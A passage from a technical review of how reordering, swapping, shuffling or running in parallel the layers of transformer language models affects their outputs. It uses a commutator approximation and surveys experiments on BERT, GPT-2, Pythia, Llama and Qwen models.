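This is approximately the commutator of the two layers. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) gives the same expression for swapping two neighbouring transformer layers.

For example, if the stream is a single number, x = 1, layer 1 adds 0.1x², and layer 2 adds 0.2x, then the stream goes from 1 to 1.1 to 1.32 in the trained order and from 1 to 1.2 to 1.344 in the swapped order. The outputs differ by 0.024. At x = 1 the updates are 0.1 and 0.2 and both derivatives are 0.2, so the formula for the commutator gives 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. This is 0.004 too small because the formula treats the curve 0.1x² as a straight line. Halving both updates would shrink the commutator to a quarter (0.005) and the error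 to an eighth (0.0005), so for small enough updates the commutator accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Two layers can also affect each other and still commute. If layer 1 added 0.1x instead, each layer would increase the other's update by 0.02, and the stream would end at 1.32 in either order. So even when two layers strongly affect each other, their order matters only if those two effects differ.

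The plain updates f_i and f_j appear in both orders only because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. This fits the finding in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (Zhao, Pascual and colleagues, 2021) that BERT's layers tend to commute mainly because of these additions. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) estimates the error from swapping two residual blocks as roughly the product of the sizes of their updates. This estimate is fair only if small updates also have small derivatives, because the commutator multiplies one layer's update by the other's derivative. A small update can have a large derivative, for example if a slight change in the stream makes an attention sublayer attend to a different token.

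### Any number of layers

With more layers, each one contributes its plain update, and each pair contributes one effect of the earlier layer on the later one:

x + Σ f_k + Σ J_j f_i

The second sum covers every pair in which i runs before j. The first sum is the same in every order. A pair that keeps its trained order contributes the same term as before, and an inverted pair contributes J_i f_j in place of J_j f_i. With the layers numbered in their trained order, the error of a reordered model is therefore

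Σ (J_i f_j − J_j f_i), over the inverted pairs with i < j

Inversions matter in this formula because each inverted pair of layers adds a commutator to the error. How far a layer has moved and whether it still has its old neighbours affect the formula only through which pairs are inverted.

*The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) contains a version of this expansion for residual networks whose layers run in a fixed order, and *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) extends the idea to more accurate approximations. The closest published result about reordering is in *Learning to Shuffle* (2026), which studies the order in which an optimizer takes its steps during training. Each step adds a small change to the weights, much as a layer adds an update to the stream, and the paper derives the same sum over ordered pairs for any order of the steps. It also proves an upper bound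 on the size of the terms the sum leaves out.

### How large the gap should be

Reversal flips the order of every pair of layers, so its error is the sum of all the commutators. A random shuffle flips each pair with probability one half, so the average error vector over all possible shuffles is exactly half the reversal error. The size of the error from a single shuffle, however, depends on the directions of the commutators.

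If the commutators all point the same way, their sizes add, and a typical shuffle has half the error of reversal. If they are all at right angles, their sizes combine by Pythagoras's theorem. For 16 layers with commutators of size 1, reversal has 120 inversions and an error of √120, or about 11.0, while a shuffle with 60 inversions has an error of √60, or about 7.7. The ratio of the shuffle's error to reversal's is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Right angles are a reasonable default because unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, but the commutators of a trained model may be related.

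Within this approximation, reversal can be at most twice as bad as an average shuffle, whatever the directions of the commutators. The average of a set of vectors is never longer than their average length, so the average size of the shuffles' errors is at least half the size of the reversal error. There is no limit on how much worse than reversal an average shuffle can be. If the commutators largely cancel when all of them are present, a shuffle that includes only some of them can spoil the cancellation and do more damage than reversal. This may be why the tabular model in *When Does Depth Help?* was more accurate after reversal. The formula explains the result in Llama 2 only if that model's commutators do not cancel too much.

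The formula also implies that the error grows quickly, but without a sudden jump, as the window of rearranged layers widens. Going from 5 to 15 layers raises the number of pairs from 10 to 105. With commutators of equal size, the reversal error would become 10.5 times as large if they all pointed the same way and about 3.2 times as large if they were at right angles to each other.

These are errors in the stream, whereas the experiments measure scores. If a score fell in proportion to the error, shuffling would lower it by 50% to 71% as much as reversal does (assuming no cancellation). Some measures instead grow with the square of a small error, which would make the range about 25% to 50%. Accuracy can follow a different pattern, because an answer stays correct until the error is large enough to make a wrong answer more probable. For example, if reversal causes an error of 1, shuffling causes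 an error of 0.6, and every answer in a test stays correct up to an error of 0.8, then shuffling leaves accuracy unchanged while reversal reduces it to zero.

So a gap much larger than a factor of two would require either a threshold of this kind or effects that involve three or more layers at once. Nobody has compared the predicted ratio with Llama 2's measured curves.

When layers run in parallel and their updates are summed, the output is x + Σ f_k, with no pair terms. A shuffle loses about half of the trained pair terms and gains equally many new ones. If all these terms are similar in size and at right angles to each other, the approximation predicts that running layers in parallel and shuffling them cause equal errors, and that reversing them causes an error 1.41 times as large. The predicted equality fits the nearly equal perplexities that Calvo González and colleagues measured in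 Llama 2 after running layers in parallel and after shuffling them. This agreement is only suggestive, because their windows covered different layers and, at eleven layers each, may be too wide for the approximation.

### A strict chain of layers

Small updates are one extreme. At the other, a layer can do nothing at all until another layer has finished. Suppose that layer A writes a feature into the stream, meaning a piece of information that other layers can read. Layer B reads it and writes a second feature, and layer C reads the second and writes a third. If a layer doesn't find the feature it needs, it writes nothing. Three layers have six possible orders:

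| Order | What happens | Features at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | Every layer finds what it needs | first, second, third |
| A-C-B | C runs before the second feature exists | first, second |
| B-A-C | B runs too early, so C has nothing to read | first |
| B-C-A | B and C both run too early | first |
| C-A-B | C runs too early, but A and B work | first, second |
| C-B-A (reversal) | C and B both run too early | first |

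The third feature appears in one of the six possible orders, and the second appears in three. Reversing the layers leaves only the first feature, which doesn't depend on any other layer.

A random order keeps a chain of n layers in sequence with probability 1/n!, which is 1 in 120 for five layers and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. On average, shuffling still preserves slightly more features than reversal, which always preserves one. The k-th feature appears with probability 1/k!, so a shuffled chain of three layers preserves 1.67 features on average, and this average never exceeds 1.72, however long the chain is. If a task needed the last feature of a long chain, either rearrangement would almost always reduce the model to guessing.

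The pairwise formula can't describe such a chain because it stops at terms with two layers. The third feature corresponds to a three-layer term, J_C J_B f_A, in which A affects C through B.

Llama 2's scores decline gradually as the window of reordered layers widens, so most of its answers cannot depend on one strict chain through all the middle layers. Shuffling even five layers would usually break such a chain, and reversing them would always break it, so the scores would have fallen almost to the level of guessing even at the narrowest windows.

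However, a gradual decline is compatible with many strict chains if each is short. For example, a chain might consist of layers 10, 16 and 22. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a window of eleven layers covers layers 11 to 21, so layer 16 still runs after layer 10 and before layer 22, wherever it lands. The chain can break only when the window reaches 13 layers. If a model had hundreds of such chains with different lengths and positions, they would break at different window widths, and the overall score would decline smoothly.

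Averaging can also make sharp failures look gradual. A two-layer chain inside the window works in half of all random orders and fails completely in the other half, which averages out to moderate damage. Some chains may matter only for certain questions, which would fit the steeper decline on mathematics and science questions. Several layers may also be able to do the same job. The gradual decline therefore shows that few answers depend on a long chain of layers with no alternative route, though individual dependences between layers could still be strong.

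### When the approximation breaks down

The formula is accurate only when the layers' total update is small, and small individual updates are not enough to ensure this. If 16 layers each add 10% to a number that starts at 1, the exact result is 1.1^16, or 4.59. The formula gives 1 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 3.8 because it omits effects that pass through three or more layers. With 2% per layer, the formula gives 1.368 and the exact result is 1.373. These layers commute, so the example shows only how much the formula omits. *Learning to Shuffle* proves a limit of the same form, in which the omitted part grows at most with the cube of the product of the number of steps and the step size, while the limit for the pair terms grows with the square of that product.

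*Transforming Rank* (2026) examines a related expansion, which splits the derivative of a whole network into parts by the number of feed-forward blocks each path passes through. When the network added each block's update at full size, the largest part came from paths through exactly three blocks, so a formula that stopped at pairs would leave it out. When the network divided each update by the number of blocks, or by the square root of that number, the largest part came from the path that skips every block.

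Each sublayer normalizes its input before using it, so a change of a given size matters less when the incoming vector is longer. Liang (2026), in *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, calculates that this sensitivity is roughly inversely proportional to the vector's length. The approximation therefore works well when the vector is long and the updates to it are small. But the formula takes all its derivatives at x, before any of the rearranged layers has run, and a large early update can change how every later layer responds.

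Reversal makes this more likely if updates grow with depth, because the layers with the largest updates then run first, when the residual stream's norm is smallest. Park relies on such growth to reassemble a 48-block network from its shuffled pieces, and begins by sorting the blocks from the smallest update to the largest.

### Commutators in real transformers

Liang tested the formula directly, but on the two sublayers within a layer rather than on two whole layers. Liang ran the attention and feed-forward sublayers of Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 in both orders on sequences of random tokens, then compared the actual difference between the outputs with the computed commutator. The median cosine similarity was 0.79 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.84 for GPT-2, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated vectors. In the last layer of each model, the average similarity fell to 0.11 and −0.19, respectively.

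Within a layer, the formula gets the direction of the difference roughly right but overstates its size by a factor of about eight in Qwen3-0.6B and three in GPT-2. Liang scaled the updates down towards zero, where the formula becomes exact. Extrapolating from there to full-size updates gives differences of about 43 for Qwen3-0.6B and 40 for GPT-2, but the measured differences were 5.4 and 12.7. If the formula overstated every commutator between whole layers by the same factor, the predicted ratio of shuffling to reversal would not change, but no one has checked this.

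For each layer, Garcia measured the size of the derivative as the largest factor by which the layer's update can magnify a small change in its input. In GPT-2 Medium this factor was about 18 in the first layer, fell from roughly 1.5 to 0.75 across the middle layers, and rose to 2.2 in the last. In Pythia-410M it was between 1 and 1.5 for a stretch of middle layers, then rose unevenly to about 12 at the end. These values are large enough that one layer's effect on another may not fade quickly. However, each value applies only to the direction in which that layer is most sensitive, and the other layers' updates may mostly point in other directions.

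Large derivatives don't have to produce large commutators. Garcia notes that two layers that compute nearly the same thing have J_i f_j ≈ J_j f_i, so the two terms of the commutator cancel. The terms may also cancel for layers that are quite different.

Garcia also measured how much swapping two layers changes a model's predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities stay the same. In Qwen3-8B, the divergence was below 0.10 for 18 of the 35 swaps between neighbours, but for none of the 67 swaps between layers two or three places apart. The formula predicts this trend, because swapping neighbours inverts one pair of layers, swapping layers two places apart inverts three pairs, and swapping layers three places apart inverts five. Displacement also grows with distance, so the result doesn't show that commutators are the cause.

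In an appendix, Lad and colleagues compare a layer's output before and after it is swapped with its neighbour. Attention outputs in GPT-2 XL remained similar deeper in the network, but those in Pythia 1.4B became more sensitive to their position. The Pythia result agrees with Garcia's finding of large derivatives in the later layers of a smaller Pythia model. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (Chang and Chang, 2025) proposes mapping commutators between parts of a transformer to predict which operations a system can safely reorder, but reports no measurements. No one appears to have published the commutators between all the middle layers of a language model.

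The strongest evidence against considering only pairs of layers comes from Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. They measured layer i's effect on layer j exactly, as f_j(x + f_i(x)) − f_j(x), without assuming small updates. In seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, a layer's effect on the next layer was too large to treat as a small correction, averaging between 0.52 and 0.80 times the size of that next layer's own update.

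They then isolated effects that need three or more layers. For three, they took the output with all three layers running, subtracted the outputs with each pair, added back the outputs with each single layer, and subtracted the input. If the formula with pairs were exact, nothing would remain. In Pythia-6.9B before training, the remainder did shrink quickly as more layers were involved, from 0.30 for pairs to 0.11 for three layers and 0.02 for six, again relative to the last layer's update. After training the values were 0.54, 0.54 and 1.40. Amber-7B had smaller values, but they too stayed roughly level from three layers to six. (The values are not shares of the update, because the different effects can overlap or cancel.)

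These effects also matter for the models' predictions. Subtracting the three-layer effect from the stream of Pythia-6.9B multiplied its perplexity by 809, while subtracting a random vector of the same length only doubled it. In Amber-7B the corresponding factors were 1.8 and 1.05. Kim and Lim always ran the layers in their trained order, so they measured how much the layers depend on each other, not how much reordering them changes the output. The averages also include layers near the sensitive ends of the stack. Even so, the results make the formula's numbers hard to trust for a wide window in a trained model.

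Interactions that involve more layers generally narrow the gap between shuffling and reversal. An interaction that requires k layers in exactly their trained order survives a shuffle with probability 1/k! and never survives a reversal. If an unrelated effect of the same size replaces each lost interaction, the shuffling error is 0.71 times the reversal error for interactions between two layers, 0.91 times for three and 0.98 times for four. Short interactions therefore explain Llama 2's visible gap more easily than long ones do. Long interactions can widen the gap in special cases, for example if three layers do harm only in fully reversed order, which occurs in every reversal but in only one shuffle out of six.

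## Whether neighbouring layers need their exact order

Swapping two neighbouring layers is the most direct way to test how much the second depends on the first. The swap reverses the order of only that pair and moves each layer by one place. Researchers have tried this on models from BERT to Qwen3-8B, and most swaps away from the ends of the stack do little harm. It is less clear why, or whether neighbours affect each other less than distant layers do.

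### Swapping and shuffling layers in BERT

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues ran an early version of this test on BERT-Base, which has 12 layers. They trained it further on part of MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model answered 80.14% of 983 held-out questions correctly. They then swapped two neighbouring layers and tested it again without more training. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on average, or roughly 20 questions.

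Zhao and colleagues then tried all 66 possible swaps of two layers. Swapping layers that were further apart generally did more damage, but the trend reversed when they were more than nine places apart. Accuracy was 62% after swapping layers 1 and 11, and 70% after swapping layers 1 and 12. They suggest that the first and last layers are similar because both work close to the input or output. That may be right, but only three of the swaps involved layers more than nine places apart, which is very little evidence for a trend.

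In a stack of 12, a swap over eight or more places also always exchanges one of the first four layers with one of the last four, so the effect of distance can't be separated from the special role of the ends. Longer swaps change the order of more layers too, because exchanging two layers d places apart inverts 2d − 1 pairs. Swapping layers 1 and 12 inverts 21 pairs. If each pair caused a loss of 2 points, as a swap of neighbours does, the total loss would be 42 points, but it was only 10. Swapping layers 1 and 11 inverts 19 pairs and caused a loss of 18 points instead of 38. Long swaps therefore did more harm in total but less per inverted pair. This could mean that the errors from different pairs partly cancel, or that distant layers affect each other less than neighbours do.

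In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept k randomly chosen layers in place and shuffled the rest, with 100 shuffles for each value of k. Accuracy fell steadily as k decreased, but the median model fell to chance, which is 33% on this benchmark, only when three or fewer of the 12 layers stayed in place. This is a harsher test than shuffling a window in the middle, because the first and last layers could move too. With four layers fixed, layer 1 moves in more than half of the shuffles.

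Three more passes through the training data then recovered much of the lost performance. When at least five layers had stayed in place, some of the shuffled models matched or beat the original. The retraining took fewer than 2,000 updates to the weights, compared with more than a million in BERT's original training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the layers are very similar. But when they built models from 12 copies of a single layer, accuracy fell to chance until they trained the models further, so the layers may instead be different but quick to adapt.

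### Why the layers can trade places

Zhao and colleagues also wanted to know which part of BERT's design makes its layers swappable. They tried removing the skip connections, the paths that add each update to the incoming vector, but BERT did not train successfully without them. So they used small convolutional networks instead, a common design for images, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits.

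In the plain version of this network, swapping two adjacent layers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Adding layer normalization, the rescaling step that transformers also use, did not help. With skip connections, swapping neighbours caused almost no drop from the original accuracy of 99.1%.

The control is convincing for the image network, since the versions differed in only one component. It also fits the commutator calculation, which relies on each layer adding to the stream. But recognising digits is an easy task that may not need many layers, so we can infer little from the tiny loss about how much reordering a language model should tolerate. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether attention contributes to the tolerance in BERT.

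### Where in the stack a swap does harm

The NeurIPS conference version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models keep 72–95% of their original top predictions when one layer is removed or two neighbouring layers are swapped. A top prediction is the token to which the model gives the highest probability. The models had no further training after the change.

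GPT-2 XL, one of the models in the study, has 48 layers and therefore 1,128 pairs of layers, and swapping two neighbours reverses the order of only one pair. For such a small change, losing even 5% of the top predictions is not negligible. Still, if each layer strictly needed the output of its usual predecessor, a single swap should ruin nearly every prediction.

Results within this range also vary greatly with depth. Lad and colleagues tested every layer of four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text. In all of them, swapping the first two layers made the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. The proposed reason is that the first layer in effect finishes turning tokens into vectors, so no later layer can work properly before it has run. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, but it left the GPT-2 models' predictions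 mostly unchanged. Swaps between the two ends did far less damage, and scores on three benchmarks followed the same pattern.

The study compares running a layer late with not running it at all. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1-2-4-3-5, while deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. In the middle of the stack, swapping did less harm than deleting. A middle layer therefore still does something useful when it runs one step late, on a stream that already contains the next layer's update. Sun and colleagues found the same on a larger scale, with shuffling and reversing whole windows of layers both doing less harm than skipping them.

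Results in an appendix on GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B may help explain why these swaps have such mild effects. In the first half of the stack, when a feed-forward sublayer ran one place early, its output was closer to the usual output at that place than to its own usual output, so it partly took over the role of the sublayer it displaced. In the second half, feed-forward sublayers mostly kept their own output, which was nearly at right angles to that of their neighbours.

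If this is typical, a swap could be harmless for two reasons. Earlier layers may adapt to their new position because much of what they add depends on the current state of the residual stream. Later layers may do separate jobs that don't depend on their order. The appendix covers only two models and doesn't test whether either reason explains the small change in predictions.

### Running neighbours at the same time

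When two layers are swapped, one still receives the other's update. Running them in parallel removes that connection, so it tests more directly whether they depend on each other. Calvo González and colleagues tried this because running two layers at once on separate processors can speed up a model. They divided a long stretch of Llama 2 7B into pairs of neighbouring layers and ran the two layers of each pair in parallel, keeping the pairs in their trained order.

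They explain this choice by assuming that shuffling neighbouring layers is less risky than shuffling layers further apart. They didn't test this by swapping near and distant layers. The table compares their results for pairs with those for the other rearrangements. The third column shows the number of pairs of layers in which the earlier layer no longer feeds into the later one, as it did in training.

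| Layers of Llama 2 7B | Change | Connections lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trained order | 0 | 6.2 |
| 15 to 25 | Shuffled | 27.5 on average | 9.1 |
| 17 to 27 | All in parallel | 55 | 9.3 |
| 4 to 29 | In parallel pairs | 13 | 9.1 |

At first sight, this strongly supports the assumption. Running pairs in parallel disturbed the order only within each pair, but it did so across 26 layers, most of the model. It did about as much damage as the other two changes, which disturbed all order in a window of 11 layers.

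If anything, a connection between neighbouring layers seems to matter more than one between distant layers. Running the 26 layers in parallel pairs of neighbours broke only 13 of their 325 connections and raised perplexity by 2.9, or about 0.22 per broken connection. Running layers 17 to 27 all in parallel broke 55 connections, 10 between neighbours and 45 between layers further apart, and raised perplexity by 3.1, or less than 0.06 per broken connection.

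This comparison is rough, because damage from different connections need not add up. The longer stretch also begins at layer 4, and shuffling early layers did much more harm than shuffling middle ones, so a few pairs near the bottom could account for much of the 2.9. But the numbers do show that a rearrangement does less harm for its length if it leaves most of the trained order intact. The same pattern appeared in BERT, where long swaps did more harm in total but less per inverted pair. The numbers don't show that neighbours depend on each other less than distant layers do.

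Calvo González and colleagues also tried groups of three layers, which worked less well than pairs. That doesn't settle the matter either, because we would expect some extra damage even if distance made no difference. A group of three breaks three connections and a pair breaks one, so covering the same stretch with groups of three breaks about twice as many.

A cleaner test would swap the two layers in each adjacent pair, giving the order 5-4-7-6 and so on up to 29-28. Over 26 layers this gives a Kendall tau of 0.92, close to the trained order, although every layer has moved. The result could then be compared with that of a few long swaps that invert the same number of pairs. If order between neighbours matters less than order between distant layers, the long swaps should do more harm. No one appears to have published this comparison.

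The tolerance for parallel pairs also depends on the task. For their benchmark tests, Calvo González and colleagues used a faster variant that combines the attention outputs of both layers before the feed-forward sublayers run. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama 2 7B scored 45.8% unmodified and 45.3% with seven pairs running in parallel, all before layer 28. With eight pairs the score fell to 40.8%, and with nine to 35.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the last two pairs removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the same nine pairs reduced the score only from 80.1% to 78.3%.

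The sudden drop on MMLU came when the pairs reached below layer 14. Perhaps the layers there do something that exam questions require and that depends on their exact order. Or the model may tolerate seven disturbed pairs anywhere, but not nine. The benchmark tests always added pairs at the lower end, so they can't separate the two explanations.

### Where the tolerance ends

Experiments on Qwen3-8B in 2026 suggest that the limits lie at particular depths. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* describes two boundaries in the model's 36 layers, one near layer 6 and one near layer 25. They showed up both in the token predictions that the model would make if it stopped after each layer, which changed sharply at layer 6, and in the test of repeating or skipping blocks of layers, where accuracy collapsed if a block crossed layer 6.

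Layers beyond the boundary near layer 25 made similar predictions, and skipping them had roughly no effect on accuracy, whereas skipping layers just before the boundary hurt it. So only the lower boundary marks where rearranging layers becomes harmful.

These results come from one model and one set of exam questions, and the paper calls them correlational. They also concern repeating and skipping layers, not reordering them. A layer the model can skip should usually be safe to move a short distance, but the swaps in GPT-2 and Pythia showed that a layer it can't skip may be safe to move as well.

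Garcia tested swaps in the same model, and the results only partly fit the two boundaries. Most of the 18 swaps between neighbours that kept the KL divergence below 0.10 were between layers 15 and 30. (The paper places all 18 there, but that range has only 15 pairs of neighbours.) The swap with the least effect was between layers 25 and 26, at the upper boundary. So whatever changes around layer 25, the layers on either side of the boundary don't need a strict order.

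The safe region for swaps seems to begin well above layer 6, so being past the first boundary doesn't guarantee that a swap is nearly harmless, at least by Garcia's cutoff of 0.10. The boundaries show which layers work in similar ways, which is related to, but not the same as, whether they can be swapped.

Llama-3.1-8B was far more tolerant. All 31 swaps of neighbouring layers produced a divergence below 0.10, and swapping layers 25 and 26 produced only 0.001. Taken literally, the count of 31 includes swapping the first two layers, which ruined every model that Lad and colleagues tested. Garcia doesn't discuss the conflict. The Llama test used 100 prompts of only 64 tokens each, so it would be worth repeating on longer text before concluding that this model has no sensitive first layer.

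### A swappable layer is not a spare one

Layers that can trade places do not necessarily do the same work. Garcia's main result is that whether two layers seem interchangeable depends on the test. Garcia swapped two layers to test whether their order matters. To test whether one layer can do the other's job, Garcia overwrote one with a copy of the other, so that the same layer ran in both places, and recorded the worse of the two possible results.

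Swapping and copying layers gave very different results in Qwen3-8B. Among 102 pairs of layers up to three places apart, the lowest divergence from copying was 0.171. For layers 25 and 26, swapping gave a divergence of 0.056 and copying gave 0.334. The middle layers of this model are specialised, yet many of them can run in either order. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying also caused little divergence for most neighbours, with 27 of 31 pairs below 0.05.

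Garcia reports that in Qwen3-8B, swapping neighbouring layers did on average between 37% and 49% as much damage as copying one over the other. For layers three places apart, swapping did nearly as much damage as copying. This model therefore tolerates a new order mostly among layers that are close together. Part of the reason may be that swapping layers further apart reverses the order of more pairs of layers.

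Training seems to create much of the difference between the two tests. Garcia followed two 24-layer Pythia models from random initial weights to the end of training. The average gap between the copying and swapping tests grew by a factor of about 7.5 in the smaller model and 11.7 in the larger one. This suggests that during training, neighbouring layers become harder to replace much faster than their order starts to matter.

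A third test used GPT-2 Medium. Copying layer 4 over layer 5, or the reverse, had little effect, with a divergence of at most 0.036. But when Garcia replaced both layers with a version that averaged their weights, the divergence rose to 1.85. Either layer can replace the other even though their weights encode the computation in incompatible ways, so relying on a single measure can be misleading.

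The choice of test matters when removing layers to shrink a model. When Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 48% if the layers were chosen with the copying test, but by only 10% or 15% if they were chosen with the swapping test, depending on how far apart they were. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose by about 40% with either test.

Two layers can strongly affect each other and still commute, so Garcia's explanation for why the swap test works in Qwen3-8B goes too far. Garcia argues that if swapping two layers is harmless, neither has much effect on the other and their updates simply add up. But swapping layers that interact strongly and commute would also change nothing, while running them in parallel or removing one would change the result. A harmless swap therefore shows that the model doesn't need the exact order of two neighbouring layers, but not that either layer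 could work without the other.

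## Whether the layers share one overall direction

A model that tolerates swaps between neighbouring layers can still depend on the order of layers that are far apart. If the middle layers share an overall direction, then for most pairs of layers, the model should work better when the two run in their trained order. The results for different pairs should also be consistent with a single ordering, so that if layer A works better before B, and B before C, then A also works better before C. Finally, the advantage of the trained order should be smaller for layers that are closer together.

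The results could instead form cycles, with layer A better before B, B better before C, and C better before A, so no single order would suit every pair.

The idea that the layers share an overall direction falls between two simpler accounts. One is a strict pipeline, in which each layer depends on the finished output of the layer before it. The other is the extreme form of repeated refinement, in which each layer improves whatever it receives, so the layers would work in any order.

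| Picture | Swapping two neighbours | Shuffling or reversing many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pipeline | Breaks the model | Both break the model |
| Overall direction | Does little harm | Reversing does more harm |
| Refinement in any order | Does no harm | Neither does any harm |

The results for Llama 2 and most swaps of neighbouring layers fit the middle row, but they don't prove that the layers share one overall direction. The commutator calculation predicts the same pattern for any model in which each inverted pair adds some unrelated error, even if nothing else connects the layers that run early or those that run late. Comparing many pairs of layers, or finding out what the layers do at different depths, would give better evidence.

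### Putting a shuffled network back in order

Park compared the pairs in a network whose block order was unknown. The trading firm Jane Street had published a puzzle consisting of the unlabelled pieces of a trained residual network, along with 10,000 inputs and the network's original prediction for each. The network has 48 blocks of two weight matrices each. Park first matched up the matrices, using a score that was at least 1.76 for every correct pair and at most 0.58 for every wrong one. Park then had to find the order of the blocks.

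The error of any proposed order is the average squared difference between its predictions and the original ones, so the trained order has an error of zero. Park proceeded in four steps:

1. Sort the blocks by the size of their updates, smallest first. This gave an error of 0.037.
2. Swap each of the 1,128 possible pairs in this starting order, one pair at a time, and record whether the error rises or falls, and by how much.
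3. Combine the results into one ranking, with a method that can also rank chess players from the results of their games. The error fell to 0.003.
4. Go through the ranking repeatedly, swapping neighbours whenever this lowers the error. After 37 swaps the error was zero.

The swaps in the second step show how closely the better orders of the pairs fit a single overall order. Forty-eight blocks form 17,296 groups of three. A group forms a cycle if A works better before B, B before C, and C before A. If a coin flip decided the better order of each pair, a quarter of the groups, or 4,324, would form cycles, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. Park found 22. The median effect on the error of the comparisons in these cycles was less than 1/200 of the median for all pairs. Every cycle spanned fewer than 15 positions in the trained order, compared with only about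 a fifth of all groups of three.

The contrast between 22 and 4,324 is weaker evidence of an overall direction than it looks, because coin flips are too easy a standard. Park measured the error against the network's own predictions, so no swap can improve on the trained order. If Park had started from exactly that order, every swap that changed the predictions would have increased the error, and there would have been no cycles even in a network with no overall direction. The actual starting order was already close to the trained order. In a separate run, 122 swaps of neighbours turned one into the other, so at most 122 of the 1,128 pairs were inverted, and Kendall's tau was at least 0.78. Swapping two distant blocks also inverts other pairs, so it doesn't test that pair alone.

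The results from swapping neighbours are more convincing. The procedure stops as soon as no swap lowers the error, so conflicts between pairs could easily have trapped it in a wrong order. Park ran it from three starting points, and it reached the trained order each time, after 37, 72 and 122 swaps. So the better order of two neighbours usually did not depend on the other blocks all being in place. However, all three starting points were fairly close to the trained order, and Park did not try a random order or a full reversal. Park leaves open whether the procedure could get stuck.

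More inversions may not always mean more damage. Sorting the blocks by the size of their output weights gave about twice the error of sorting them by the size of their updates (0.076 against 0.037), but the resulting order took 72 swaps to repair instead of 122. If few of those swaps were wasted, the order with fewer inversions had the larger error.

This is the clearest evidence of a single direction in any trained network, but the network is very different from a language model. It predicts one number from 48 input numbers, and its blocks have no attention or normalization. Sorting by update size also worked well as a first guess, and the growth of updates with depth could instead explain why reversal does so much harm.

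### Four stages in language models

Lad and colleagues give the most developed account of an overall direction in language models. After studying 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, they propose that a model processes text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers concentrates on nearby tokens |
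| Feature engineering | Works out meaning in context | The sense of a word is easiest to read from the stream in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns meaning into candidates for the next token | The model's uncertainty about the next token starts to fall around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower the probability of certain tokens become common near the end |

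The evidence for the second stage comes from two measurements. Lad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the stream after each layer to decide whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The classifier's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. They also converted the stream after each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. In the first half of the stack, these predictions stayed spread over many tokens. The middle layers therefore seem to contain information about meaning that the model has not yet turned into a prediction.

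Some neurons in the feed-forward sublayers strongly raise the probability of particular tokens. These prediction neurons begin to appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber them in the last few layers.

The account would explain why order matters between distant layers but much less between neighbours, which mostly belong to the same stage. It may also explain the gap in Llama 2. If Llama 2 changes from the second stage to the third near layer 16, the centre of every rearranged window, reversing a window puts the layers that form predictions before those that work out the meaning. A shuffle leaves about half of the pairs of layers on opposite sides of that boundary in their trained order.

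This is a guess, because Lad and colleagues did not study Llama 2 and never moved a layer by more than one place. One could test it by comparing swaps of two layers in the same stage with swaps of two layers equally far apart but in different stages.

Most of the evidence for the stages also concerns where things are, and does little to show whether later layers need the earlier ones. For example, Lad and colleagues identified prediction neurons from their output weights, which stay the same wherever the layer runs. A neuron that raises the probability of "Paris" would still push in that direction if its layer ran ten places early, but it might not activate at the right time.

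One experiment changed the computation by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row. The final predictions became more certain when the block was in the second half of the model, and doing this at 80–90% of the depth improved some benchmark scores. This supports the idea that late layers sharpen predictions, but it doesn't show what they would do if they ran early.

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. Two stages may overlap within one layer, and different tokens may take different routes. They present the stages as a way to reconcile gradual refinement with specialised components, so their account is much looser than a strict pipeline.

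### When the answer appears before the intermediate fact

Questions that require several facts can test whether the layers work in a strict sequence. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, one would first identify France and then Paris. Some earlier research suggested that language models find such facts in order, with the intermediate fact appearing in earlier layers than the answer.

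Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this often isn't so. (The title refers to the order in which facts appear; the layers always ran in their trained order.) They took the vector at one token and layer, inserted it into a separate prompt, and checked which person, place or thing the model then described. They used questions that needed two, three or four facts, and kept only those where the model answered both the full question and every part correctly.

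In Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact in 37.2% of two-fact questions, 46.0% of three-fact questions and 69.8% of four-fact questions. On average, the answer to a four-fact question became readable around layer 4, and the first intermediate fact between layers 5 and 6. Two-fact questions still followed the expected order on average, with the intermediate fact at about layer 5 and the answer at layer 10.

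The comparison has a weakness because Liu and colleagues read the intermediate fact at the end of the question's subject (the word "Tower" in the example) but the answer at the end of the whole question. By then the model has processed the request for a capital, so some city may be readable in early layers as a plausible guess. This can't account for the whole result, because at the last token alone, the four successive facts first became readable at layers 19, 13, 6 and 4 on average, the reverse of the logical order. These averages leave out cases in which a fact never became readable, so they don't all cover the same questions.

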